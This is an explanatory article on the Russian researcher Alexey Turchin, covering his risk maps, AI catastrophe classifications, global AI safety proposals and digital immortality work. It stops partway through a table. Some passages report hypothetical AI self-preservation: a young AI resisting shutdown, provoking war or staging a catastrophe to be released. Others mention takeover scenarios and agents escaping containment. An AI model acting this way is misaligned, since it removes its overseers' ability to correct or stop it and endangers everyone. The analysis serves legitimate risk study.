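# Alexey Turchin: his career and his work on human extinction, AI and life extension

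## From Moscow State University to a book on human extinction

Alexey Turchin (born 1973; also spelled Alexei) is a Russian independent researcher and transhumanist who writes about how humanity could die out and how it might survive. Since about 2007, he has worked on the subject mostly by collecting every scenario or remedy he can find, including far-fetched ones, and sorting them into charts. Readers go to him for that breadth and for his detailed work on odd proposals, such as turning old nuclear submarines into shelters from a global catastrophe. His other subject is life extension, and he records his own life in the hope that a future AI could use the record to reconstruct him. Search results often mix him up with Peter Turchin, the historian of social collapse, and Valentin Turchin, the physicist.

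A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could do severe damage to humanity worldwide. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that wars and plagues have done damage on that scale more than once. The narrower term "existential risk" means a danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people worldwide, but humanity recovered, so it was a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

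Turchin is a transhumanist, meaning he thinks people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), he writes that nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI are improving exponentially and will mature this century, when they could bring either radical life extension or complete extinction. His work on life extension and his work on extinction therefore rest on the same premise, and a reader who doubts the exponential growth has reason to expect both outcomes later. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's short history of existential risk studies, describes a first wave of research that also grew out of an openly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook.

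### Studies, translations and the transhumanist movement

Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and graduated in 1997, according to *Round results*, the AI company GoodAI's page introducing the winners of a 2018 competition. The *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with existential risks, is long out of date and still lists him as attending the university. From 2007 he was the Russian Transhumanist Movement's expert on global risks.

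Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a social movement"), date that movement to 2003 and trace it to the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society. It started its educational work with a website about immortality, and immortality has remained its main concern. According to its mission statement, either people do nothing and humanity perishes, or they build a wonderful future together, "including for ourselves".

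Members disagreed on the route. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015), an ethnography of the movement, describes supporters of cryonics, people who planned to transfer consciousness into robotic bodies, and a continuing disagreement over what a person is and whether religion has any place in the project. Valeria Pride, who runs the Moscow cryonics company KrioRus, recalls in ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry* that enthusiasts began holding regular seminars on life extension in the early 2000s, with invited scientists. In 2006 eight of them founded KrioRus, which stores the dead in liquid nitrogen in the hope that medicine will eventually be able to revive them.

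Turchin also brought the English-language literature on extinction into this milieu. GoodAI credits him with translating around 20 of its main articles into Russian, including work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The Lifeboat Foundation lists some of them: Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a factor in global risk, Bostrom's survey of extinction scenarios, a paper on systematic errors in how people judge risks, and a primer on the doomsday argument, which uses our position in time, or in the order of births, to estimate how long humanity is likely to last.

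Turchin (2019) later argued, in *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019*, that Russia in particular should care about these risks because it combines advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance for risk and an urge to catch up militarily with the West and China. A global catastrophe might therefore start there, while most of the work on prevention is done in the United States, Britain and Sweden. As evidence, he cites a rate of air and road accidents ten times that of developed countries. This tells us something about safety habits, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe.

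The physicist Richard Carrigan had asked whether radio signals from extraterrestrials might need decontamination. In an early article called "Is SETI dangerous?", which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, Turchin described a more serious threat. If a self-improving AI is possible, then a civilization that has one could broadcast pieces of its code to naive listeners, who would run it and be wiped out. In his scenario, the message opens with video in a format that any engineer could recognize from the markers at the end of each line and picture. In the video, the aliens teach their language and promise great benefits to whoever executes the program. The argument assumes both that such an AI is possible and that there is a sender. The same page mentions a Russian novel, *Walk in the forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering.

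Turchin has worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow since 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, and by 2018 he was listing himself as a vice president. The activist Mikhail Batin, profiled in *Mikhail Batin* on the longevity site Lifespan.io, started the foundation in 2008 after a career in business and politics. The same site's *Building Support for the War Against Aging* says it was originally meant to support research into life extension techniques. In practice it has campaigned and raised funds more than it has done laboratory work. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the group's main goal as making radical life extension a global initiative, with more money for gerontology, genetics, regenerative medicine and related fields.

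Anya Bernstein, a Harvard anthropologist, did a year and a half of fieldwork among Russian transhumanists. In an interview with Kuchinov, published as *Anya Bernstein*, she named Batin and Turchin as key figures and said their politics had changed. Around 2017 they began to argue, quite loudly, that nobody can attain immortality under capitalism, and Turchin was the more insistent. On this view, drug companies competing over immortality treatments would end up chasing grants and laundering money. Bernstein found nothing like it among American transhumanists, most of whom are libertarians. She also heard very little from the Russians about what sort of society should come afterwards. They answered that survival comes first, because without work on immortality everyone now alive will certainly be dead within a century.

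### The books of 2008 and 2012

Turchin's first large work on extinction was *Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of human extinction in the XXI century*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, lists it as a 2008 publication of Lulu.com, a self-publishing service. A separate entry for Bostrom's foreword, *Parenthetical Word* (2008), describes the work as an online book, the second volume in a series called Dialogues about the Future. Turchin was still working on the Russian text in 2008. The records give no separate date for the English edition, so the 2008 date is secure only for the Russian version.

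The foreword's odd title is probably a literal translation of the Russian *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean either opening remarks or, in grammar, a parenthetical word. V. Prajd, one of the two series editors listed in Bostrom's entry, is presumably Valeria Pride of KrioRus. So the book came out of the Moscow transhumanist circle, with a foreword by the best-known writer on the subject in English, whose work Turchin had been translating.

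Batin and Turchin wrote *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), a large-format hardcover of 263 pages, for a wider public. The full title ends with *Immortality or Global Catastrophe*. They argue that technology is moving so fast that civilization faces a choice between physical immortality and disaster, perhaps within this century, and that every individual shares responsibility for the outcome. They want to push readers to act, and they offer practical steps toward extending life and preventing a catastrophe.

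The book repeats the movement's mission statement at greater length and has the same weakness. Its title gives only two outcomes, but medicine could also improve a good deal over the century without anyone becoming immortal or a catastrophe ending civilization. Writers who set out to recruit their readers have a motive to leave out that middle outcome. The omission doesn't make the two extremes wrong, but the book is advocacy as well as forecasting, as its stated purpose makes clear.

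### From lists to maps

The charts that Turchin calls maps, or roadmaps, grew out of his work on the first book, as he describes in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, a post on LessWrong. In 2008 he took the manuscript for review to a family friend, a geologist named Aranovich, and they discussed a published idea for a probe that would sink to the Earth's core inside a huge drop of molten iron. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic had objected that the channel behind such a probe could let gas escape from the core and kill everything on the surface. The geologist replied that his own institute had designed a simpler and cheaper version, with a nuclear reactor that melts its way down, but had no money to build it, and Turchin suggested that it would be wise not to build it.

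He was struck by how easily he had found this out. If a family friend with no interest in extinction happened to know of a new way to cause it, he reasoned, specialists in other fields must know of many more. He started a list and soon had about 100 items, though he admits that not all of them were really dangerous.

He then rearranged the list on the model of the periodic table, where an empty cell may indicate an undiscovered element. One axis of the map is the basic mechanism of a risk, and the other is the historical period in which it could strike. He grades each entry as main, possible or hypothetical. The timeline follows the inventor Ray Kurzweil's model, in which exponential growth produces super-technologies around the middle of this century. The comparison with the periodic table is slightly generous, because chemists could predict missing elements from a real regularity, while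 no such law connects the mechanism of a catastrophe with its date. An empty cell in Turchin's chart is still a useful prompt for thought.

One LessWrong reader also complained that the map mixed extinction with the collapse of civilization, included things that merely sound bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin answered that collapse and dangerous ideologies raise the probability of extinction, and promised to move them to a separate line for "second level risks". Another reader asked where the probabilities for 2030 and 2050 came from. Turchin replied in *A map typology of human extinction risks* that the figures were "more or less arbitrary". He chose them to show that the danger is high and growing, and to reach a total of around 50 percent, in line with earlier authors such as Martin Rees, who gave 50 percent for a century. The map's figures are therefore not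 independent support for those estimates.

By then he was putting most of his effort into maps because they drew more interest than plain text with similar content. He planned to open each chapter of the book with one. He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map, which showed prevention methods, but he offered none for the map of risks because he did not want to encourage people to be too creative.

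### The map of prevention plans

The map of prevention methods is the better illustration of the technique because Turchin wrote a paper to accompany it. In the paper, he complains that there are plenty of ideas for saving humanity, but nobody has put them in order, so nobody can tell which to try first. He gathered around 100 of them, including 21 from a public appeal on LessWrong and other networks in 2015, and classified them by two variables.

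The first is the line of defense. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive it. If nobody survives, Plan C is to leave records from which a later civilization might learn about humans or even revive them. Below these come improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help, and bad plans that would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent, such as deliberate depopulation. Turchin's Plan A is the remedy closest to the cause, because that leaves time for a second try. For nuclear war, Plan A is to prevent it, the next line is a missile shield, and the last is civil shelters. He recommends that humanity prepare all the lines at once and use them one after another.

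The second variable is the stage of work: research into the risk, then preparation (promotion, funding, infrastructure), then a version with present technology, then an advanced version. Beyond the last stage lies what he calls indestructibility, a state in which the chance of a global catastrophe is close to zero. These are some of the rows:

| Plan | Research | Preparation | Low-level realization | High-level realization |
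|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international cooperation | Risk modelling | Social support | A "super UN" | High-tech shields |
| A: beneficial superintelligence | Promotion of AI safety | AI alignment theory | Slowing other builders of strong AI | A global superintelligence |
| B: space colonization | Space station | Moon and Mars | Solar system | Interstellar travel |
| B: refuges | Bunkers | Military submarines | Ark-submarines | Nanotech-based refuges |
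| C: records of humanity | Durable data disks | Time capsule on the Moon | Space memorials | Nanobots in space |

Refuges are part of Turchin's Plan B, which he divides into resilience, escape into space, and hiding on Earth. The hiding places include bunkers, ships, Antarctic settlements and remote islands, but he thinks old nuclear submarines are the best. In a separate study, he and B. P. Green split the submarine project into eight stages, with costs from one million to one hundred billion dollars and preparation times of 5 to 30 years. The simple versions are cheaper, so somebody is more likely to build them, and they are ready sooner, so they protect people for longer. But they help against only a small range of disasters, such as a medium-sized asteroid or some pandemics.

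The grid's columns also fit the refuge row loosely, since it puts a bunker under research and a military submarine under fundraising. In the Plan B rows, the columns rank ideas by technical ambition, from what exists now to what may never exist, rather than marking the steps of one project.

A harder problem for Plan A is keeping dangerous technologies and dangerous people apart, which is what Turchin means by prevention. This gets more difficult as the technologies become cheaper and more people can use them. He sees four ways to get enough control: a collaboration of all nations, monitoring by citizens, a takeover by a friendly AI, and a totalitarian world government, which he lists as a possibility but says he does not advocate. Uniting the planet without a war is hard, citizens cannot compel those who insist on secrecy, and an AI that takes over has to work the first time. Turchin acknowledges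 the circularity of relying on AI, writing that "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk".

He concludes that all four lead to almost the same outcome, a global surveillance system that uses some form of AI. Anyone who finds that outcome intolerable has to dispute the premise. The need for total monitoring shrinks if defenses get cheaper as fast as weapons do, or if society's foresight grows faster than its technology, which he mentions only as an auxiliary solution.

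The map makes it easy to see how proposals relate. In 2018 Turchin knew of only one comprehensive plan backed by a real actor, Elon Musk's, and its parts fall under different plans on the map. OpenAI, the brain-implant company Neuralink, solar power and electric cars belong to Plan A, the Mars colony to Plan B, and the disk of human data that Musk launched on a Falcon Heavy rocket to Plan C. This makes it clear that the Mars colony duplicates what refuges do at far greater cost, and that it offers very little protection against an AI that can travel along communication lines. The map also shows where plans conflict. Most can run side by side at first but exclude each other later, when the question becomes who holds power over the whole Earth.

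The chart cannot show which remedy works best, because a cell for messages to aliens looks the same as a cell for AI alignment theory. To rank the plans, Turchin uses a separate measure, the change in the total probability of catastrophe per dollar spent, adjusted for the harm a plan might do and for the other plans it would displace. Assuming that catastrophe is otherwise certain and that nobody carries out any other plan, he estimates a 10 percent chance of success for some version of Plan A, 1 percent for Plan B and below 0.01 percent for Plan C. He does not show how he derived these figures, and he concedes that probability is an awkward concept for events that have never happened.

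By these figures, if the first two plans succeed or fail independently, doing both gives a 10.9 percent chance of success (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), so Plan B adds less than one percentage point. By Turchin's own measure, refuges are more cost-effective than prevention only if they cost less than a tenth as much, before any adjustment for side effects. The paper gives a price range for submarines but no price for Plan A, so its suggestion that Plan B could be more cost-effective is a guess. The guess is reasonable, since submarine refuges are unlikely to lead to tyranny.

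Turchin's preferred plan begins with public awareness, international cooperation and decentralized monitoring. It then moves to a democratic "super UN", later helped by a narrow AI that watches for risks and cannot improve itself. The backups are submarines, islands and bunkers as Plan B, and engraved disks and frozen DNA under the surface of the Moon as Plan C. Turchin grants that the plan has no agent to carry it out, because it describes what humanity could do as a whole, and humanity does not act that way.

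## Papers with David Denkenberger on AI catastrophe

Turchin's regular co-author on AI is David Denkenberger, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. According to his homepage, Denkenberger also researches resilient foods, and he co-founded and directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on preparing for global catastrophes. The two have written a color scale for comparing dangers to humanity, a classification of AI catastrophes, a chapter on military AI, a survey of ways to make every AI in the world safe, and a paper on simulations. Turchin lists the Science for Life Extension Foundation as his affiliation on the AI papers.

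### The classification of AI catastrophes

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) grew out of a map of AI failures that Turchin had drawn about three years earlier. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to cover the risks that lie between the familiar fears of mass unemployment and of the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent AI that uses people as raw material because someone gave it the goal of making paperclips. They count only disasters that kill everyone or end civilization, so they leave out car accidents, unemployment as such, and futures full of suffering.

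Their table has two axes. The first is the AI's power. Narrow AI is good at a single kind of task, young AI is somewhat above human level and already improving itself, and mature AI has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to grow more powerful with time, so each row also roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. The second axis is whose agency causes the disaster: careless, malicious or profit-seeking humans, the AI itself, a bad fit between the AI and its makers, several agents in competition, or nobody. People can use this axis to decide where to aim prevention. Counting subdivisions, the table has about 80 cells, and roughly a third of them contain an example.

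In the top rows, AI is still a tool. A narrow-AI virus can adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it, though it can't improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one that reads someone's email and writes a plausible next message, such as a note about the new version of an article. It could then spread to cars, power stations, home robots or weapons. They don't think a virus confined to one of these areas would cause extinction. That would take many viruses at once, or one designed to do as much damage as possible that infects almost every computer. In another scenario, ransomware keeps its takings in cryptocurrency and pays people to spread it and add new features, so it improves even though it can't rewrite itself.

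Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI is dangerous because it has to act quickly. Its owners may switch it off and rivals may overtake it, so it must secure its own survival before it can pursue any final goal. At this stage, even a benevolent AI would behave almost like a paperclip maximizer. An AI that could build nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone, but a young AI lacks such means and might have to provoke a nuclear war or release a bioweapon. In the "jailed AI" scenario, the AI stages a catastrophe so that its operators will release it to help them.

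Conflict between AIs requires at least two of similar strength, and many writers at the time expected the first AI to leave all others far behind. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that it may not have time to do so. They assume about 100 teams, all within two years of each other and with evenly spread dates of success, which leaves about seven days between successes. This gap depends heavily on the number of teams. They also write that there are only around ten main players, and with ten teams the gap grows to 73 days. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, they start from 1,000 teams in one year and get about eight hours, but admit that most such teams work on narrow AI. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the number of teams, is that a team may launch its AI before it is ready if it learns that a rival has started. Even two friendly AIs could fight, for example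 if one's goal was to protect people's moral autonomy and the other's was to make them happy whether they liked it or not.

The strangest cells concern an AI that already runs the world. If it halts, everything it controls may stop, including critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defenses against other AIs. It might halt because of a bug, because it has finished its task, or because it meets a "philosophical landmine". For instance, it could reason that no observed fact can justify a goal, so its own goals are arbitrary and there is no point in going on. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Alan Turing's halting problem and write that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing showed only that no single method works for every program, and people can still prove that a particular program will stop or keep running. Turchin and Denkenberger call late-stage halting a low-probability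 event.

The table also has a column for harm from having no AI. If fear of superintelligence delays it for decades, thousands of amateur biologists may learn to make dangerous pathogens while nobody has a system powerful enough to stop them.

Turchin and Denkenberger call a risk "orphaned" if it appears in the literature but is missing from current scientific discussion. It may be neglected because other risks are more fashionable or because groups of researchers are in conflict. A likely example is the risk in a story they retell from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, published in 1964. People ask an AI to stop population growth, and it recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment, which together activate a dangerous pair of genes. An inclusive catalog of risks is a good way to correct such neglect.

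Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from their several dozen scenarios that no single solution can cover all the risks of AI. The length of the list doesn't support this, because anyone can lengthen a list by dividing its entries, and many of these scenarios have the same cause. The paperclip maximizer, the AI that kills people for their atoms, and the AI that fills the universe with printed smiles because it was told to maximize happiness all have the wrong goals. A reliable method of alignment, or giving an AI goals that match human values, would deal with all three. Turchin and Denkenberger also leave the scenarios' relative probabilities to future work. If one scenario accounted for 90 percent of the danger and forty others shared the rest, a remedy for that one would be nearly enough.

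A better argument for the same conclusion needs only two cells. A narrow-AI virus may do exactly what its maker wants, so alignment doesn't help against it. A ban on AI might help, but it would leave people exposed to the dangers in the column for AI's absence. Neither alignment nor a ban prevents every danger, but how much that matters depends on the probabilities. In later surveys such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These overall estimates don't show how the risk is divided among the cells.

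### The table in 2026

Turchin and Denkenberger based their dates for human-level AI on a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. They also report that around a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. It did not arrive by then, but 2061 now looks too late. As of late 2026, the best AI systems prove major mathematical theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they still fall short of experts in much other work.

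Several cells in the narrow-AI rows now have real counterparts. AI systems write convincing phishing emails and find flaws in software, the two skills in which Turchin and Denkenberger thought a narrow-AI virus might surpass humans, and armed forces use AI to help choose targets. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the leading developers generally test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that an industry body lists weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous behavior as agreed areas of concern. The young-AI rows have partial counterparts at most, and the mature-AI rows have none. AI agents have sometimes broken out of the environments meant to contain them, but none has tried to take over the world.

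Today's models also fit the rows badly, because they are too general to count as narrow AI but, unlike young AI, don't yet improve themselves without people. The closest match is a short passage on "prosaic AI", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for powerful AI built from existing methods, mainly neural networks. Turchin and Denkenberger thought such a system would have limited ability to improve itself but could still be dangerous as a weapon or a "global brain".

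Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the dangers more simply. They ask whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Every possible case falls into at least one of the five resulting categories, which a collection of examples can't guarantee. But their scheme doesn't sort cases by how powerful the AI is, so it shows less clearly which dangers come first. They also set aside extinction through falling birth rates, while Turchin and Denkenberger include AI-made entertainment so addictive that people stop having families. The two schemes do overlap. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended extinction, robots trade mostly with one another and give up farming because solar panels are more profitable. This is very close to the "ascending economy" in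 the 2018 table, an automated market that no longer needs people.

Chin cites the table's two axes as earlier work and says that the categories in the wider field seem "fairly subjective". This criticism also applies to Turchin and Denkenberger's table, since the person who fills it in decides what counts as a separate scenario. Chin instead describes six risks by seven attributes and then traces the steps from hazard to harm. This is more useful for prevention, because a cell that names a disaster doesn't show where someone could interrupt it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a separate section on deriving a pathway's probability from its structure. The 2018 list also looks small next to the database behind MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which holds more than 1,700 AI risks, catastrophic and otherwise, from 74 frameworks.

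### A color scale for extinction

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), Turchin and Denkenberger had already proposed a way to compare risks without relying on exact probabilities. They modeled it on the Torino scale, which uses five colors to communicate the danger from an asteroid according to its size and the probability of an impact. Their scale has six colors, and each also stands for a level of effort that they took from a list by the researchers Tonn and Steifel.

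| Color | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programs, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
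| Red | 10–100% | Loss of control over AI | Rationing, population control, strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to begin | Extreme war footing |

Turchin and Denkenberger prefer colors to numerical probabilities partly because extinction is a one-off event with no frequency to measure, and there is little hard data on new technologies. A figure such as the 19 percent chance of extinction this century, taken from a survey of experts, therefore looks more precise than it is. A government also can't tell from a probability how urgent a risk is or whether anyone can prevent it. They argue that the right response rarely depends on the exact number, since an asteroid impact with a probability of 5 percent calls for nearly the same measures as one with a probability of 25 percent.

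Yet if the impact would kill everyone, their own scale puts those two asteroids in different colors. Five percent is orange and calls for a Manhattan Project, while 25 percent is red and calls for rationing and population control. Any scale with thresholds has trouble at the boundaries, but here crossing one also changes the recommended policy drastically. The red measures also make little sense for AI, since population control would not make it safer.

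A risk's color also depends on judgments that readers can't see from the color alone. For nuclear war, Turchin and Denkenberger start from a roughly 10 percent chance this century of a war that brings down civilization, and they estimate a 10 percent chance that a collapse becomes an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 1 percent, well inside the orange band. But they also quote Luke Oman, who studied nuclear winter and put the chance that a severe one would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With his figures, the result is at most 0.001 percent, the top of the green band. Their higher number may be right, because Oman was estimating the effects of one smoke scenario, while they also count a failure to recover afterwards.

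The red for AI is even harder to interpret. Red officially means a chance of at least 10 percent, but a second table in the paper lists non-aligned AI at 1 to 10 percent, with a worse outcome, the end of all life on Earth. In a post announcing the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger explained that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe but that the required level of prevention is known, so the color stands for the level of prevention. This is circular unless there is an independent way to decide how much prevention AI needs, and that decision depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. A reader of the post raised a simpler objection, that the label "global warming", which is yellow on the scale, should specify a severe form because some warming seems very likely to cause trouble this century.

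Purple is for immediate dangers, and Turchin and Denkenberger knew of none in 2017. They wrote that AI would be rated purple if we could be sure that strong AI will appear within 100 years and would probably be harmful. The first condition is much closer to being met now than it was then, but people still disagree about the second.

### Global solutions and their reviewers

Most proposals for AI safety explain how to make one AI safe and leave open what happens if somebody elsewhere builds a dangerous one. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such proposals local and look for global ones, which would make every AI on Earth safe. Brian Patrick Green works at a center for applied ethics at Santa Clara University. Turchin wrote the draft, and his co-authors reviewed and edited it. They sort the global solutions into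 four groups:

- **No AI.** Governments ban advanced AI or cut off something it needs. The authors counted around 200 chip factories in the world, and closing them would stop the supply of new computers, though the existing ones may already be enough. Enforcing a ban would take something like a world government.
- **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI prevents all others. If it were American and shut down a Chinese project, that could be an act of war, so even the intention to build it might provoke a preemptive strike. A milder form is the "AI Nanny" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a system somewhat above human level that keeps the planet under control while people work out how to build something better.
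- **Many AIs.** A network of AIs polices its own members, much as an immune system stops a cancerous cell. This works only if no single AI outgrows the rest, and a rogue acting in one place might still kill everybody quickly, for example by making a biological virus.
- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system through brain implants or uploaded minds. The technology is far off, and a more powerful AI might later arise inside the system and have no need for its human parts.

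Turchin and Denkenberger consider a world without advanced AI an acceptable outcome but reject it as a policy, because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and competitive pressure would defeat it. They instead favor five approaches: Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", in which many narrow tools replace a single agent; models of human minds; organizations in which people and AI improve together; ready-made AI modules with limited abilities; and safety sold as a service, like antivirus software. They expect three of the five to support some kind of AI police, a return to the global surveillance in which all of Turchin's prevention plans had ended. They acknowledge that a customer could use a purchased safety service to align an AI with a dangerous goal.

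An earlier version, called "Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem", won a top prize of $3,000 in 2018, according to *Denkenberger Wins Top Prize in AI Challenge*, a notice from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, where Denkenberger then taught. GoodAI ran the contest to find ways to reduce the dangers of a race to build AI. The competition received 59 entries and offered $15,000 in prizes. Five judges scored anonymized entries on impact, feasibility, likely acceptance, ethics and novelty. One judge, Roman Yampolskiy, also edited the book containing the chapter on military AI, but the anonymity reduces concern about favoritism.

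The journal's three anonymous reviewers were more critical, as their published exchange with Turchin and colleagues shows. One found the text "somewhat chaotic and messy", closer in places to a policy paper than an academic one, and mainly a survey of other people's work. This reviewer asked for an original perspective, and declared the article "sufficiently improved" after Turchin and colleagues added one to the introduction and wrote a new final section.

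Another reviewer recommended publication but doubted that the paper was a classification, since the four headings didn't take much thought. The same reviewer objected that the authors had fixed views of what AI is and how it would emerge, and assumed that today's states and profit-driven economy would survive its arrival. In reply, the authors stated their assumptions openly and shifted the focus to how local and global solutions fit together. The published title no longer contains the word "classification". The remaining reviewer wanted a clear thesis and better definitions, questioned a passage on messages to future AI, and asked how the paper related to big data, the journal's subject. The authors removed the passage and explained that by AI they meant the far more capable descendants of current systems that process big data.

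The doubt about the classification was justified, and the revision didn't remove it. The authors write that all global solutions depend on one main variable, the number of AIs that will eventually exist. None, one and many are values of that variable, but "humans inside AI" is not, and the examples in that group range from a single uploaded mind to a network of them. The new final section gives the paper a point of view, but it lists the five favored approaches without comparing them on any common measure. The reviewer had also asked what will determine the outcome, and the authors answered that it depends on unknown variables such as the speed of AI progress.

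## Digital immortality and messages to a future AI

Turchin prepares for his own death much as he wants humanity to prepare for extinction, with several lines of defense. In *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (2019), he compares the scheme to a nuclear plant, where emergency rods, a containment building and an exclusion zone back up the normal control rods. Plan A is to stay alive until advanced AI arrives, by fighting aging and avoiding other causes of death. Plan B is cryonics. Plan C is digital immortality, recording so much about a person that a future AI could reconstruct them. Plan D is a set of long shots that require nothing from the person, chiefly the possibility that everyone already survives somewhere in a large enough universe.

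Even a complete cure for aging would not prevent fatal accidents. Turchin takes the yearly risk of death for a ten-year-old American girl, 0.000084, as about the lowest a human body can have, and calculates a life expectancy of 5,925 years, but a constant risk of that size gives an average of about 11,900 years (1 ÷ 0.000084). Either way, the person eventually dies, so the last step of Plan A is to move the mind into a computer, where it can have backup copies.

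Each plan is a backup for the one before it, but people have to prepare the first three while they are alive. Someone who dies in an accident at 40 can no longer sign a cryonics contract or write down childhood memories. Turchin sees a 90 percent chance of radical life extension by 2100 if no catastrophe intervenes, which is too late for most people now alive, and he puts the chance that cryonics works at around 10 percent. The plans can also be combined, since recordings might fill in memories that a frozen brain has lost.

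The comparison with a nuclear plant has a weakness, because engineers want safety layers that fail for different reasons, whereas Turchin's first three plans all end with a mind running on a computer under the control of a friendly superintelligent AI. If that AI never arrives or is hostile, all three plans fail. Turchin acknowledges this dependence, which explains why his work on immortality keeps returning to AI safety.

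### Quantum immortality

The main version of Plan D is "quantum" or "big world" immortality, which depends on two premises. The universe must contain a continuation of every person at every moment, either because it is infinite or because it constantly splits into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A continuation in another branch must also count as the same person. If both are true, whenever someone dies in one branch, they live on in another.

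The main objection is that the person survives in a smaller share of the branches after each life-threatening event. Someone who cares about that share loses almost everything by dying, even if the share never reaches zero. Turchin acknowledges this problem and adds that the idea is useless to anyone who cares about their relatives, who are still bereaved in most branches. The typical survivor would also be extremely old, ill and barely conscious.

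He suggests combining Plan D with cryonics. Suppose, for illustration, that cryonics works in one branch in ten and that a person lives to 150 without it in one branch in a billion. Nearly all survivors at that age would then be revived cryonics patients. This improves the typical survivor's outlook, but cryonics still fails in nine branches out of ten.

Turchin described another long shot to the Mormon Transhumanist Association in a talk called *You only live twice* (2019). A future AI would collect all surviving evidence about the past and simulate human history from about 5,000 years ago. It would then copy each mind, at the moment of death, into an afterlife that suits the person's beliefs. The AI would fill gaps in the evidence at random, and Turchin relies on other branches of the universe to produce the people it gets wrong. The AI would skip the experience of severe pain so that the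 resurrection doesn't repeat history's suffering.

### Recording a life

Plan C goes back to Turchin's youth. According to Vice, a Hungarian girl at his school died in the early 1990s, and he decided to bring her back. He planned to interview her friends and feed their memories into a supercomputer he would build himself. But no computer could do this, and he could find little information about her.

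He has been collecting information about himself more thoroughly. Since 2015, he has carried an audio recorder that runs constantly and uses about $20 worth of batteries a month, and he uploads the files without listening to them. He also keeps copies on M-Discs, which are supposed to last up to 1,000 years. He buried some of the discs in a can in the Russian countryside with a sample of his DNA.

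Turchin thinks passive recording isn't enough, so he and the neuroscientist Igor Trapeznikov began recording his brain activity by EEG. They were designing sessions in which a person answers questions, draws, plays music and sings. They turned this into a company, Digital Immortality Now, which planned to offer EEG sessions, filmed interviews and data storage for around $1,000 a client. Turchin said that at a much higher price, people would do better to buy cryonics. Ariadne Arendt, who headed the London branch, also presented the service as a way to record a grandmother's memories for the family, and Vice's reporter suspected that this might be its only real use. The value of the EEG data is especially doubtful, because scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, and nobody knows how to recover a particular memory from that.

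### Sideloading

Large language models let Turchin try Plan C without waiting for superintelligence. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) explain how to model a living person by giving a language model a book-length prompt and correcting it with that person's feedback. They took the word from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man tries to make a model of himself that can help his son.

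The prompt begins with general instructions that work for anyone. They include around 30 rules for using the personal files and for writing out the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as his speech. The instructions also set the scene. Turchin prefers an ordinary day when a friend calls, because he found that dramatic events, such as the character's own resurrection, make the character behave less like the real person.

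The next file lists facts, starting with the most predictive, such as age, nationality and native language. Turchin recommends at least 100 facts, preferably 500. Minor details, such as the name of a literature teacher, go into a separate memory file that the system searches as needed. A style file holds chat logs. By the summer of 2024, Turchin's facts file contained about 300,000 tokens (pieces of text a few characters long), and his memory file, mostly 15 years of diaries, about 800,000.

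He judges the result by four measures:

| Measure | How Turchin judges it | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Standard questions about school, friends, particular years and his research | 70% correct |
| "Vibe" (style and personality) | His own verdict of "me" or "not me", and friends' opinions | 20% accurate |
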